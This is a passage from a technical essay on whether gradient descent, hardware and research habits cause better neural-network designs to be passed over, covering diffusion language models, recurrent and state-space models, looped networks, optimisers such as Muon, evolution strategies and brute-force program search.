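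The training objective can affect which architecture is most efficient. Wang and colleagues found that an encoder-decoder needed less computation than a decoder-only network at every block size they tested (7.8 against 9.6 times for blocks of 32). Yet most large diffusion models still use a single decoder-only network, a design inherited from left-to-right models. If the field had started with diffusion, it might well have settled on a different standard design.

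### When text runs short

Diffusion looked better when researchers limited the amount of text and let models reread it. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained 100 models of each kind on 25 to 100 million distinct tokens. With 100 million, the best left-to-right model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes through the data and got worse with more. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 passes and was still improving. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, also found that diffusion models overtook left-to-right models, at sizes of up to 8 billion parameters. In one comparison, a diffusion model trained on half a billion distinct tokens did about as well as a left-to-right model trained on 1.5 billion.

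Prabhudesai and colleagues estimate that the computation diffusion models need to overtake left-to-right models grows as the amount of distinct text to the power 2.17, so ten times as much text requires about 150 times as much computation.

Much of the diffusion models' advantage may also come from comparing them with left-to-right models that had too little protection against memorisation. Left-to-right models memorise text they see too often. Standard ways to discourage this include weight decay (pulling all the weights slightly towards zero at each step) and dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training). In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained models of 0.6 billion parameters repeatedly on 3 billion tokens. The ordinary left-to-right model averaged 46.8% on six tests, and the diffusion model averaged 48.1%.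 The left-to-right model reached 50.0% with stronger weight decay and 51.3% with dropout in its layered networks.

That could still be unfair to diffusion, which might benefit from the same treatment. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, therefore strengthened the weight decay for both. Their 257-million-parameter models had these losses:

| Weight decay | Left to right | Diffusion |
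|---|---|---|
| Usual | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

The diffusion figures are upper limits, so the bottom row is close to a tie. Ni and colleagues had also tried dropout, which narrowed the gap without closing it, so the exact settings evidently matter. I would credit diffusion with a large advantage only if it had one when both sides were well tuned, and the comparison above doesn't show that.

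Blanking and reordering seem to help ordinary models when text is scarce. Xu and colleagues added a second next-token loss on partly blanked copies of each text, on top of strong weight decay, and estimate that this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a small model on 75 million tokens and always tested it from left to right. Presenting half of the texts backwards lowered its best loss from 4.015 to 3.910. Combining backwards texts with a few random wrong words and some predictions of tokens further ahead lowered it to 3.805. Left-to-right training alone had therefore missed something in the text that the model could learn with its causal mask in place.

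### Better, cheaper or more studied?

There is little evidence that decoder-only models became dominant because they were more capable. After instruction tuning, encoder-decoders matched them at up to 8 billion parameters, and decoder-only models improved when each prompt token could also attend to later tokens in the prompt. Diffusion models have also become competitive with some commercial models. Inception, a company that specialises in diffusion models, released Mercury 3 in October 2026. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports that Mercury 3 outperforms GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, two models built for speed, while running four to eight times as fast.

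Efficiency better explains the preference for left-to-right models. A decoder-only model learns from nearly every token in a single pass and can reuse its earlier computation when it writes. Even in the row of Wang and colleagues' table most favourable to diffusion, the diffusion model takes three times as much compute to train. Google avoided most of that compute by building DiffusionGemma from Gemma 4, a finished left-to-right model. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) says the conversion took less than 10% of the original number of training tokens. The converted model produces about 20 tokens per pass and can still write from left to right with only slightly worse results, so much of what Gemma 4 had learned was useful in either mode. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (2026) describes another hybrid, which drafts several tokens by diffusion and then checks them in left-to-right mode.

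Compute doesn't explain why left-to-right models won out over encoder-decoders, since the difference in training compute was small and encoder-decoders took less compute to use. The GPT models' head start probably mattered a good deal. Companies built their software around next-token prediction, and researchers spent years tuning its settings. Ni and colleagues and Prabhudesai and colleagues both trained their diffusion models with settings that others had tuned for left-to-right training. Chen and colleagues say that switching to diffusion is impractical partly because its software is immature. They also cite the many passes it needs for good quality and its difficulty with writing texts of varying length.

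Gradient descent also trained all of these alternatives, and they mostly learned the same abilities, though some needed more resources than others. This weakens the objection that the head start hid a better design. However, the controlled comparisons stop at 8 billion parameters, so they would have missed a difference that appears only in much larger models.

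## Are better architectures passed over because they are hard to train?

The alternatives to left-to-right models in the last section mostly use transformer layers, which gradient descent trains well. Researchers have also proposed many designs that it trains badly or slowly, but they usually drop them. They keep a design if it meets three conditions. The slopes must neither shrink to almost nothing nor grow enormous as they pass back through the network. Training must keep the thousands of small processors in a modern chip busy at once. And the design must improve steadily with size, because researchers test ideas on small models and rarely get to train a large one without promising results from small ones.

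### Gradients that vanish or explode

Backpropagation finds the slope for an early layer by multiplying together the slopes of all the later layers. If each of 100 layers passes on 90% of the signal, the fraction that reaches the first layer is

0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000027

and that layer hardly learns. If each layer multiplies the signal by 1.1 instead, the product is about 13,800, and a single update can wreck the weights.

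Residual connections, with which each transformer block adds its result to a running total, largely solve this:

output = x + f(x)

A residual block outputs x + f(x), so its slope is 1 plus the slope of f. If the slope of f is 0.01, the signal through 100 blocks grows by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7. Without the added x, the factor would be 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. The signal stays a manageable size only if each block makes a small change. If the slope of f were 0.9, the factor would be 1.9¹⁰⁰, or about 10²⁸, so engineers also use small starting weights and normalisation.

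Recurrent networks have the same problem along the length of the text. Their internal state changes at every token, so the slope from the thousandth token back to the first passes through about 1,000 updates. Keeping 99% at each update leaves 0.004% at the end. LSTMs and similar networks reduce the loss with a forget gate, which in one common form is

new state = f × old state + (1 − f) × update

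If f is 0.999, 37% of the signal remains after 1,000 steps along the direct route. The gate made recurrent networks much easier to train, but they were still slow.

### The hardware lottery

An architecture's speed depends on the chips it runs on. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker used the title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

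Hooker's main example is deep learning. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at multiplying large tables of numbers, which is most of what a neural network does. Graphics chips, which companies had developed for video games and animation, turned out to be good at it. In 2012, Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, other researchers did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics chips.

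The available hardware once held neural networks back, but now it favors them. Developing a new chip took two to three years and typically cost $30–80 million when Hooker wrote, so manufacturers design for methods that people already use. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to handle rotated objects better. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on graphics chips. That doesn't show that capsule networks would have succeeded on other hardware, and Hooker acknowledges that this kind of claim is hard to test.

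For recurrent networks, the mismatch is easier to measure. The fastest parts of an Nvidia chip multiply blocks of numbers of fixed sizes. *M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading program for recurrent networks that fills these blocks by processing 16 texts at once. Large models often leave room in memory for only a few texts per chip. With four texts, the program pads the other twelve places, wasting 75% of that computation.

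### Following a shuffled deck

If the filter does remove something valuable, the likeliest candidate is serial depth, the number of computing steps that can happen one after another. Tracking a shuffled deck shows why it matters. Take five cards and swap the cards at the stated positions:

| Swap | Order of the cards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
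| 2 and 4 | C D E B A |

Doing the second swap before the first would have given E D A B C. Parity depends only on the number of ones, but here the order of the swaps matters too.

A recurrent network can store the current order of the items in its state and update it at each swap. It performs one more step for each token, so its serial depth grows with the length of the text. This also makes it slow to train, because it can't compute the state after token 500 until it has computed the state after token 499. A transformer trains faster because it processes all the tokens together, but its number of layers stays the same however many swaps there are.

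State-space models looked like a way to have both. They are recurrent networks with a linear update:

new state = a × old state + b

where a and b can depend on the current token. (In practice the state is a list of numbers and a is a matrix.) Two of these steps in a row give

a₂(a₁ × state + b₁) + b₂ = (a₂a₁) × state + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

which has the same form as one step. A computer can therefore merge neighbouring steps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and get through 1,024 steps in ten rounds. A nonlinear function between the steps would prevent this.

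However, the popular versions lost the ability that recurrence was supposed to provide. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) proved that two of them, S4 and Mamba, have much the same limits as transformers. If a standard conjecture about circuits is true, none of the three can track the deck through arbitrarily many swaps with a fixed number of layers. Mamba's update only rescales each number in the state separately, so it cannot exchange two of them.

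The researchers then trained all three designs on the 60 orders that an even number of swaps can produce. With a fixed number of layers, none learned the task, while a simple recurrent network learned it with one layer. The three designs also did worse than the recurrent network on easier tasks with 60 states.

This theorem, too, may matter only for very long inputs. Any two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement, so swaps can be merged in pairs just as linear steps can, and twenty rounds of merging are enough to combine a million swaps. There may therefore be weights that let a 100-layer transformer track any deck people would actually ask about. If such weights exist and the transformer still fails, then training didn't find them, as seemed to happen in the cycle task, and the failure is relevant to premise 3.

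### Repairs to the linear state

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal also tried to fix this by updating the state with a full matrix that depends on the current token, which can mix the numbers in the state. This model learned the task with one layer and could still be trained in parallel.

Using a full matrix for every token takes a lot of computation, so later work looked for matrices that need less. DeltaNet, another linear recurrent design, changes the state along only one direction at a time. In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) found that the usual DeltaNet and Mamba unnecessarily restricted their matrices' eigenvalues to between 0 and 1. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a particular direction.

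Parity shows what this rules out. Start with a state of 0. Leave it alone when the next bit is 0, and when the bit is 1, use

new state = −1 × old state + 1

For the bits 1, 1, 0, 1, the state goes 1, 0, 0, 1, which is the parity so far. If the multiplier must be positive instead of −1, a long run of ones makes the state approach a limit or grow without bound. Once rounding hides the differences between successive states, the network can't distinguish an odd number of ones from an even number. Grazzi and colleagues proved that any linear recurrent network of this kind with only positive eigenvalues fails on parity for long enough inputs.

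Tracking cards as they are swapped requires the same change. Suppose two numbers in the state are 7 and 3. With factors limited to between 0 and 1, the relevant DeltaNet update can average them to 5 and 5, which loses the difference between them. Doubling one term in the formula allows a factor of −1, which lets the update swap them to 3 and 7.

Gradient descent can find these solutions. Grazzi and colleagues trained diagonal models to compute parity on strings of up to 40 bits, then tested them on strings of up to 256 bits. Widening the range of factors to −1 to 1 took the models from guessing to a perfect score. Transformers mostly failed to learn parity, but the wider range gave diagonal models a compact solution that training could find.

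The repaired models keep most of the speed. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, estimate the least time each kind of design needs if it has as many processors as it can use. For a text of a million tokens, their estimates work out roughly as follows:

| Design | Least time, relative to a transformer | Can follow a five-card deck through any number of swaps |
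|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1 | No |
| S4 and Mamba | about 1 | No |
| DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues | about 3 | Yes |
| Nonlinear recurrent network | about 20 | Yes |

The figures ignore constant factors and depend on unproved conjectures. In practice the last row is usually much worse, because programs run nonlinear networks one token at a time. But these networks can also do more. They were the only ones that did well on a test of whether two points in a graph are connected.

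Training doesn't always find such solutions. Mishra and colleagues trained several designs to track the order of three objects through 128 rearrangements, then tested them on up to 512. A version of DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues didn't learn the task. A more powerful variant, which can represent the solution in theory, was nearly perfect up to 256 rearrangements and then got worse. Two nonlinear networks stayed above 99.5% accuracy throughout.

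One of these was Mishra and colleagues' own design, M²RNN. They attribute the poor performance of older recurrent networks on language mainly to their small state, rather than to the nonlinear update that researchers often blame. M²RNN stores a table of numbers instead of a list, so it holds far more with the same number of weights. The table also fits the chip's multiplication blocks without padding. The update still has to run one token at a time, so the researchers tried using it sparingly. Replacing a single recurrent layer in a larger model with an M²RNN layer improved accuracy about as much as replacing all of them, and slowed training by less than 6%.

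### What a fixed-size state can't hold

Recurrent networks have disadvantages besides slow training. In the doctoral thesis *Expressivity and Learnability of Sequence Models*, Bhattamishra (2026) compares how large recurrent networks and transformers must be to do a task on inputs of length N, and finds that recurrent networks can be smaller for some tasks and transformers for others.

Suppose a network reads N symbols and then a number p, and has to give the symbol at position p. A recurrent network doesn't know which symbol it will need, so its state has to hold all of them. For a million random bits, that takes a state of about a million bits, whatever the update rule. A transformer still has access to every position, so it only needs a way to tell the positions apart. Lists of length proportional to log N are enough, because a space with k dimensions has room for exponentially many directions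 that are nearly perpendicular. (If p came first, a small recurrent network could just count to it.)

| Task | Transformer | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Give the symbol at a stated position | Small, with one layer | Grows with N |
| Decide whether two strings are equal | Small, with two layers | Grows with N |
| Find the most similar earlier example and copy its label | Small, with two layers | Grows with N |
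| Check that brackets match, with limited nesting | Grows with N, with one layer | Constant size |

"Small" here means that the size grows only with the logarithm of N or a power of that logarithm. When Bhattamishra trained both kinds of network on tasks like these, each generally learned the ones it could represent compactly. The thesis shows only a narrow advantage for recurrent networks, though, because the bracket result covers only single-layer transformers, and large models have more than one layer. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn likewise conclude in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) that state-space models and transformers have overlapping but distinct strengths.

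The obvious response is to combine recurrence and attention in one model. For example, suppose a program stores a long list of bits, makes a series of swaps among five variables that point to places in the list, and then looks up the bit that one variable points to. A model needs recurrence to track the variables and attention to look up the bit. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that a model with both kinds of layer can run such a program at any length, while a model with only one kind cannot (again assuming the circuit conjecture). In their experiments, the hybrid's accuracy stayed essentially perfect as the task got longer, while the transformer and the recurrent network both got worse. Without negative eigenvalues, the hybrid's accuracy fell to 57% at 128 swaps, not far above guessing.

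*Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) proves a similar advantage without the conjecture. It also shows that the advantage remains even if the models can write a short chain of thought whose length is proportional to the logarithm of the input's length.

### Running the same layers repeatedly

A network can also gain serial depth by looping, which means sending its internal results through the same layers several times before producing an output. The number of loops can change with the problem without changing the number of weights.

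Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters and trained it on 800 billion tokens. It has two layers that read the input, four that loop, and two that produce the output. With 32 loops, the signal passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, more than Llama 3.1 405B has.

Training such a model takes several precautions. The researchers chose the number of loops at random for each training step, so that the model would work with different numbers of loops. They fed the original input back in at every loop, and found that only one of the normalisation schemes they tried worked at scale. They also ran backpropagation through only the last eight loops. This limits memory use, but the looped layers get no direct training signal about earlier loops. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes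 another safeguard, a gate biased towards passing the state on unchanged.

Geiping and colleagues' model did better on reasoning tests as it used more loops, up to about the amount of computation a 50-billion-parameter model uses. Its scores on school mathematics problems kept improving over many loops, while its scores on a test of simple science facts levelled off early. The team had the resources for only one large run, so it couldn't measure how the benefit changes with model size.

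Chain of thought also adds serial depth, and it works with an ordinary transformer. But a written token from this model's vocabulary of 65,536 carries at most 16 bits, whereas a loop passes on 5,280 numbers at every position. Looping also needs no examples of written reasoning. However, as *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) explains, each loop adds another full pass through the repeated layers, and standard software stores separate attention results for each loop. Storing these results for 32 loops of Geiping and colleagues' four repeated layers would take as much memory as storing them for 128 ordinary layers.

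Much smaller looped networks have attracted attention for their puzzle scores. The best known is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. It has 27 million parameters, in two transformer modules that each keep their own state, according to *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026). *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) reports tests on Sudoku, mazes and ARC-AGI. In an ARC-AGI puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model followed later in 2025.

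It is unclear how much the looping contributes to their ARC-AGI scores. Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *BDH-CQ* that both systems learn the evaluation tasks through training and use a separate identity for each task. Unlike a person, or a language model reading its prompt, they don't pick up a new rule just from seeing the examples. Their high scores are still impressive for such small networks, but they are weak evidence that the design improves reasoning.

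BDH-CQ avoids this problem. The company Pathway designed it to read the example grids into a recurrent memory, loop internally, and write the answer, all with fixed weights. With 150 million parameters, it solved 118 of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks (29.5%) within two attempts, at a computed cost of $0.0007 per task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on its low setting scored 34.2% at about eleven times that cost, after a price cut. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reports that the researchers see this as the start of a "post-transformer" era.

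This is weak evidence for that conclusion because it compares a model trained only on ARC-style puzzles with a general-purpose model. Pathway has also kept the exact update rules secret, so outsiders can't compare its model with a transformer of the same size trained on the same data to see how much the design contributes.

In a follow-up test, Engdahl and colleagues had the looped network sort coloured bars by height after seeing examples with two to four bars. It was nearly perfect with up to five bars, then got 29 of 36 answers right with six, 8 of 24 with seven and 1 of 24 with eight. On another run with eight bars, it got none of 24 right, but adding one eight-bar example to the prompt raised this to 13. A looped network has the serial depth to sort longer lists, but this one hadn't learned a procedure that works at any length.

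Geiping and colleagues' model is therefore the only one of these four with a real test on language. The results for the other three come from puzzles.

### How much does a better design gain?

If the training filter had hidden a much better architecture, a carefully matched comparison should sometimes reveal one that improves faster with size. The best recent test is *Olmo Hybrid*. Merrill, Li and colleagues trained transformers, recurrent networks and hybrids at seven sizes of up to about a billion parameters, with the same data and optimiser settings. They then fitted this formula to the loss of each design:

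loss = E + A / (parameters)^α + B / (training tokens)^β

The exponents α and β set how fast the loss falls as models and datasets grow. The differences in these exponents between designs were too small to distinguish from noise, as Millidge's account predicts.

The hybrid did have a better coefficient for data, 83.7 against 94.9 for the transformer, with both exponents fixed at 0.22. If everything else is equal, the transformer needs

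(94.9 / 83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.8

times as many tokens to bring the last term down to the same value. The researchers' full projection is a saving of 1.3 times at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times at 70 billion. That could be worth a fortune to a company, but the same gain is available to anyone willing to train a transformer for longer, so long as the data last.

The projections also show how small trials might mislead. On the fitted curves, a purely recurrent model with 1 billion parameters needs more data than a transformer to reach a certain loss, but one with 70 billion needs only about 60% as much. A laboratory that tested only the smaller size could reject a design that would need less data at the larger one. The projections extend far beyond the models actually trained, so they are a reason to run the larger test, not evidence that a breakthrough was missed.

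The team did check the hybrid at a larger size. It trained a model with 7 billion parameters as a close match for the transformer Olmo 3 7B, but with recurrent layers in place of three-quarters of the attention layers. The hybrid reached the same accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer tokens. At the end of pretraining, the scores were mixed:

| Test area | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo Hybrid 7B |
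|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 |
| Programming | 19.6 | 17.1 |
| Multiple choice, science and technology | 64.0 | 67.4 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 71.9 | 75.5 |
| General questions | 68.5 | 66.8 |

The hybrid did worse at programming, although the theory suggests it should do better, since working out what code does means tracking variables. It moved slightly ahead after another stage of training, but that stage wasn't identical for the two models. The hybrid was also much better at finding information in texts of 64,000 tokens, scoring 85.0 against 70.9. Part of that gap may be because the layers it replaced could look back only 4,096 tokens.

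Merrill and colleagues hypothesize that a model with a more expressive design learns more of the many small tasks implicit in ordinary text, and so learns more from each token. This would explain why the hybrid gained on tests unrelated to shuffled decks, but other differences between the layers could also explain it.

Several leading open models are already hybrids. Examples listed by Merrill and colleagues include Nvidia's Nemotron-H, Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5. Developers have a practical reason to switch, because hybrids need less memory for long texts. At 32,000 tokens, a typical attention layer has to store about 120 times as much as one of Olmo Hybrid's recurrent layers.

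The last three of those models use DeltaNet layers without negative eigenvalues, even though the method for allowing them has been known since 2024. Grazzi and colleagues proved that such recurrent layers can't compute parity by themselves on long enough inputs. Models with negative eigenvalues trained stably and efficiently at up to 1.3 billion parameters. They did about as well as the originals on general language and, for DeltaNet, better on code and mathematics. In this case a more capable design went unused even though it was easy to train, perhaps because developers have little reason to notice its benefits when they use ordinary language tests.

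## Do other ways of searching find networks that gradient descent misses?

Gradient descent set the weights in every design compared so far. A more direct way to find out what it misses is to keep the design the same and search for the weights with another method.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A small network generated each image by computing every pixel's colour from its coordinates and its distance from the centre. Visitors saw 15 images at a time and picked the ones they liked, and the site made new images by randomly changing the networks behind their picks. The networks started small and grew as some of these changes added units or connections.

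Kumar and colleagues made the second network by rewriting the evolved one in standard layers, replacing its weights with random ones, and training it with SGD to match the skull. The two networks' pictures look identical.

The two networks look very different inside. Each network's only input is a position, so a unit's activity across all positions forms a picture. In the evolved network, these pictures are symmetric from early on, and separate units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, they show irregular patches, and the left and right sides match only at the output. Changing one weight in the evolved network can widen the skull's mouth or make the skull wink, while changing one in the trained network only distorts the picture.

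Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internals fractured (it stores one idea in several unconnected pieces) and entangled (unrelated ideas interfere with one another). They suspect language models have the same problem. GPT-3 could add 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals. GPT-4 gets both right, which could mean that it has a single way of adding or just that its separate ways now cover more cases.

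Both skull networks compute the same function, so SGD didn't miss an ability here. At most, it missed a version that would be easier to build on.

The comparison also favours evolution. Picbreeder's visitors kept whatever looked interesting and weren't aiming for a skull. People tend to like symmetry, so the search could drift towards pictures that small, regular networks draw easily. SGD had to match a picture chosen in advance, and its loss depended only on the pixels. When Woolley and Stanley gave the same evolutionary algorithm fixed Picbreeder images to match in 2011, it also produced networks with many more units and connections than the originals. Kumar and colleagues therefore suggest that the fixed target may matter more than gradient descent, and they don't claim that Picbreeder's method is better in general.

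### Can gradient descent find the tidier network?

In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026), Do, Shah and colleagues kept the evolved network's wiring, gave the remaining weights new random values and trained them with Adam. The retrained networks had partly organised internals, with many symmetric units, but were never as organised as the original.

They also started with a densely connected network and repeatedly removed units that nearly duplicated others in the same layer, retraining after each round, until only 343 of 5,477 weights remained. To score the result, they nudged each weight in turn and had a vision-language model judge whether the picture still showed a skull. Networks pruned to the same size by three standard methods scored zero, while theirs always scored above zero. For each image, the score peaked at a particular number of layers and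 dropped quickly with more or fewer.

Do and colleagues argue that tidy solutions get rarer as networks get wider. In their formula, if a picture needs two building blocks and the network has three layers, tidy solutions make up at most 0.9% of the good weight settings at a width of 10, and about 0.01% at a width of 100. This would support premise 4, because a bigger network would make the problem worse. But the formula doesn't give the chance that training ends at a tidy solution, and all the experiments use networks that draw pictures.

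Another approach is to change the loss. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, added a second network that tries to squeeze the first network's activity into a few numbers and then rebuild it:

total loss = task loss + λ × rebuilding error

Regular patterns are easier to rebuild, so this loss favors them during gradient descent. The second network trains only on the activity it already rebuilds best, which stops it from adapting to the irregular parts. With this loss, some networks trained to draw a Picbreeder butterfly had much more symmetric internals. The results varied with the random starting weights, and the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less well.

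The same method had a larger, measurable effect on arithmetic. Sheppard and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, where x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y, after subtracting multiples of 97. For example, 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98. There are 9,312 such problems, and the transformer trained on half of them. A typical run fits its training problems within 1,000 steps but gets almost none of the others right until much later, when its accuracy suddenly climbs. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. With the new loss applied to the transformer's attention weights, grokking came much sooner:

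| Training | Median steps to 99% on unseen problems | Runs that got there |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 1,255,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Ordinary loss and weight decay | 98,000 | 8 of 8 |
| New loss | 11,000 | 6 of 8 |
| New loss and weight decay | 8,000 | 8 of 8 |

The step counts leave out the training of the second network, and the researchers tuned the method by trial and error. Another version, without weight decay, succeeded in only one of eight runs. Still, the first row is a reason not to infer premise 3 from a failed run. Plain gradient descent could find the general rule every time, but someone who stopped after a million steps would usually have concluded that it couldn't.

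### Different optimisers reach different solutions

The choice of optimiser can change the result even when the network, data and loss stay the same. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, both starting at zero, and one training example that requires 3a + b = 10. The slope of the loss for a is always three times the slope for b, so gradient descent moves a three times as far and ends at a = 3, b = 1. A simplified version of Adam moves both weights by the same amount and ends at a = b = 2.5. Both solutions fit the example perfectly, but on a new input where the model's output is just b, the first predicts 1 and the second predicts 2.5.

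Muon, a newer optimiser that several companies use to train large language models, treats each layer's weights as a table. The gradient for the table is a sum of independent patterns of change. If one pattern is 100 times as strong as another, plain gradient descent moves the weights 100 times as far along it, while Muon moves them equally far along both.

*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) proves that simplified versions of Adam and Muon reach different solutions to a simple regression problem, and finds that the two optimisers also produce structurally different weights in practice. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) proves that they tend toward different solutions in a much broader class of networks. These proofs may not describe Muon as people run it, because the usual program only approximates the equalising step. *From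 Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) proves that on linear classification this approximation is enough to remove the idealised version's bias toward particular solutions.

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) shows how an optimiser can affect generalisation. The paper uses a network with seven input channels and seven output channels, which share a middle layer. Each channel encodes the numbers 1 to 4 in its own way, and the task is the same for every pair of channels. The network trained on 14 of the 49 pairs. With SGD, it also got the other 35 right, because SGD learns the strongest pattern first, which here was a rule shared by all the pairs. With a simplified Muon, it fitted the training pairs just as well but memorised them separately.

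That order can also do harm. In another experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues used images of handwritten digits, each with an added pixel that revealed the correct answer. SGD relied on the digit's shape for longer than Muon did when the pixel was faint, but when it was bright, SGD learned the pixel first and Muon did better.

Muon did better in larger experiments. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained image networks and language models of up to 354 million parameters. The models trained with Muon handled corrupted images and text better than those trained with Adam, and adapted better to new tasks. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports that Muon also learns rare classes more evenly. These findings are consistent if giving weak patterns equal weight helps when they are rare facts,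 which are common in natural text, and hurts when they are coincidences.

Second-order optimisers take into account how changing one weight alters the slopes for the others. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit dataset, one after another. Networks trained with Shampoo, an optimiser that approximates second-order information, forgot less of the earlier versions than those trained with SGD or AdamW. Pascanu and colleagues conclude that the functions a network can express depend in practice on the optimiser as well as the architecture, because training may never reach some functions that the architecture allows.

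So a claim that "gradient descent" can't find some network needs to specify the optimiser. But in these experiments, changing the optimiser made a network more robust, more general or less forgetful at tasks that networks trained with other optimisers also learned. None of the experiments produced an ability that large models had lacked.

### Searching without slopes

Evolution strategies search for weights without backpropagation. The program makes many copies of the network, adds small random changes to each copy's weights, and scores the copies. It then updates the original:

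change in weights ∝ average of (score × random change)

Changes that raised the score get more weight in the average, so the network moves towards them. If the random changes are tiny, this average closely follows the gradient. If they are larger, it follows the slope of the average score across a neighbourhood, which can be informative where the exact slope isn't. In the hand-built parity network, for example, a random change big enough to flip one of the hard on-off switches does change the score.

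Each trial in an evolution strategy gives only one number, while backpropagation gives a slope for every weight with a similar amount of computation. Evolution strategies are therefore better suited to adjusting a finished model than to training one from scratch. In 2025, Xin Qiu and colleagues used them to fine-tune language models with billions of weights. Fine-tuning this way starts from weights that gradient descent has already found, and the small changes keep the search in the same region.

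Evolution strategies also face the limits on learning hidden parities. A score averaged over many examples is a statistical query, so the same lower bounds apply when the scores are imprecise.

### Gwern's catapulting conjecture

Gwern Branwen's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes keeping gradient descent but using it very differently. Branwen starts from much the same puzzle as Skalse, which is why language models make simple mistakes that people don't, even though they predict text better than people and can memorise a page after one reading. He argues that training settles at the nearest good solution, a mixture of memorised text and shortcuts, while the networks that contain the true rules are far away.

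To reach them, Branwen would train a model with perhaps 100 trillion weights on only about 100 million words of very varied text, or about a million weights per word. The learning rate would repeatedly rise to push the network out of narrow, memorised solutions (the "catapulting"), then fall to let it settle into broader ones. Branwen expects such a model to know fewer facts and do worse on many benchmarks, but to generalise more like a person.

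The idea is speculative, and Branwen knows of almost no research on training models of that size. He suggests a test using arithmetic that would take less compute. Researchers would set aside the hardest 0.1% of problems, train small models with many different schedules, and measure how quickly errors on those problems fall as training increases. They would look for a schedule with a better exponent, regardless of which one is ahead.

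Suppose errors fall as compute to the power −0.1 with ordinary training and −0.2 with catapulting, but catapulting starts with four times as many errors. Catapulting catches up when compute has grown by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million. Researchers who only compared the errors of small models would reject the better method, but they could identify it early by comparing the exponents. They would then inspect the trained network to check that it contains an algorithm for arithmetic.

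Grokking is the best evidence for the conjecture, because it shows a network moving from memorised answers to a general rule. But division modulo 97 has an exact rule, and the network saw half of all possible problems. A model trained on ordinary text has neither advantage. The proposal is also hard to refute at full scale. Branwen expects catapulted models to look bad for most of their training, so a supporter could always say that a failed run was too short. The arithmetic test would make the proposal easier to refute. If the test succeeded, premise 3 would be true of the way companies train models now but not of gradient descent.

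### Trying every short program

We can also search for a program instead of a set of weights. Many functions that are hard for networks to learn have very short programs. For example, one line of code can compute the parity of ten chosen bits.

The simplest method tries every program, shortest first, until one fits all the examples. It needs surprisingly little data. Suppose there are 10²⁰ candidates, which is the number of 20-character strings with an alphabet of ten characters. A program that is wrong on 5% of inputs has a chance of

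0.95¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁻²³

of passing 1,000 random examples. Even with 10²⁰ candidates, the chance that any program this bad gets through is only about 0.5%. It makes no difference whether the inputs are 20 bits long or 20,000.

At a billion programs per second, the search would take about 3,000 years, and each extra character in the program would make it ten times longer. SGD has the opposite problem. Its steps take little compute, but it can need exponentially many examples, as with the hidden parities.

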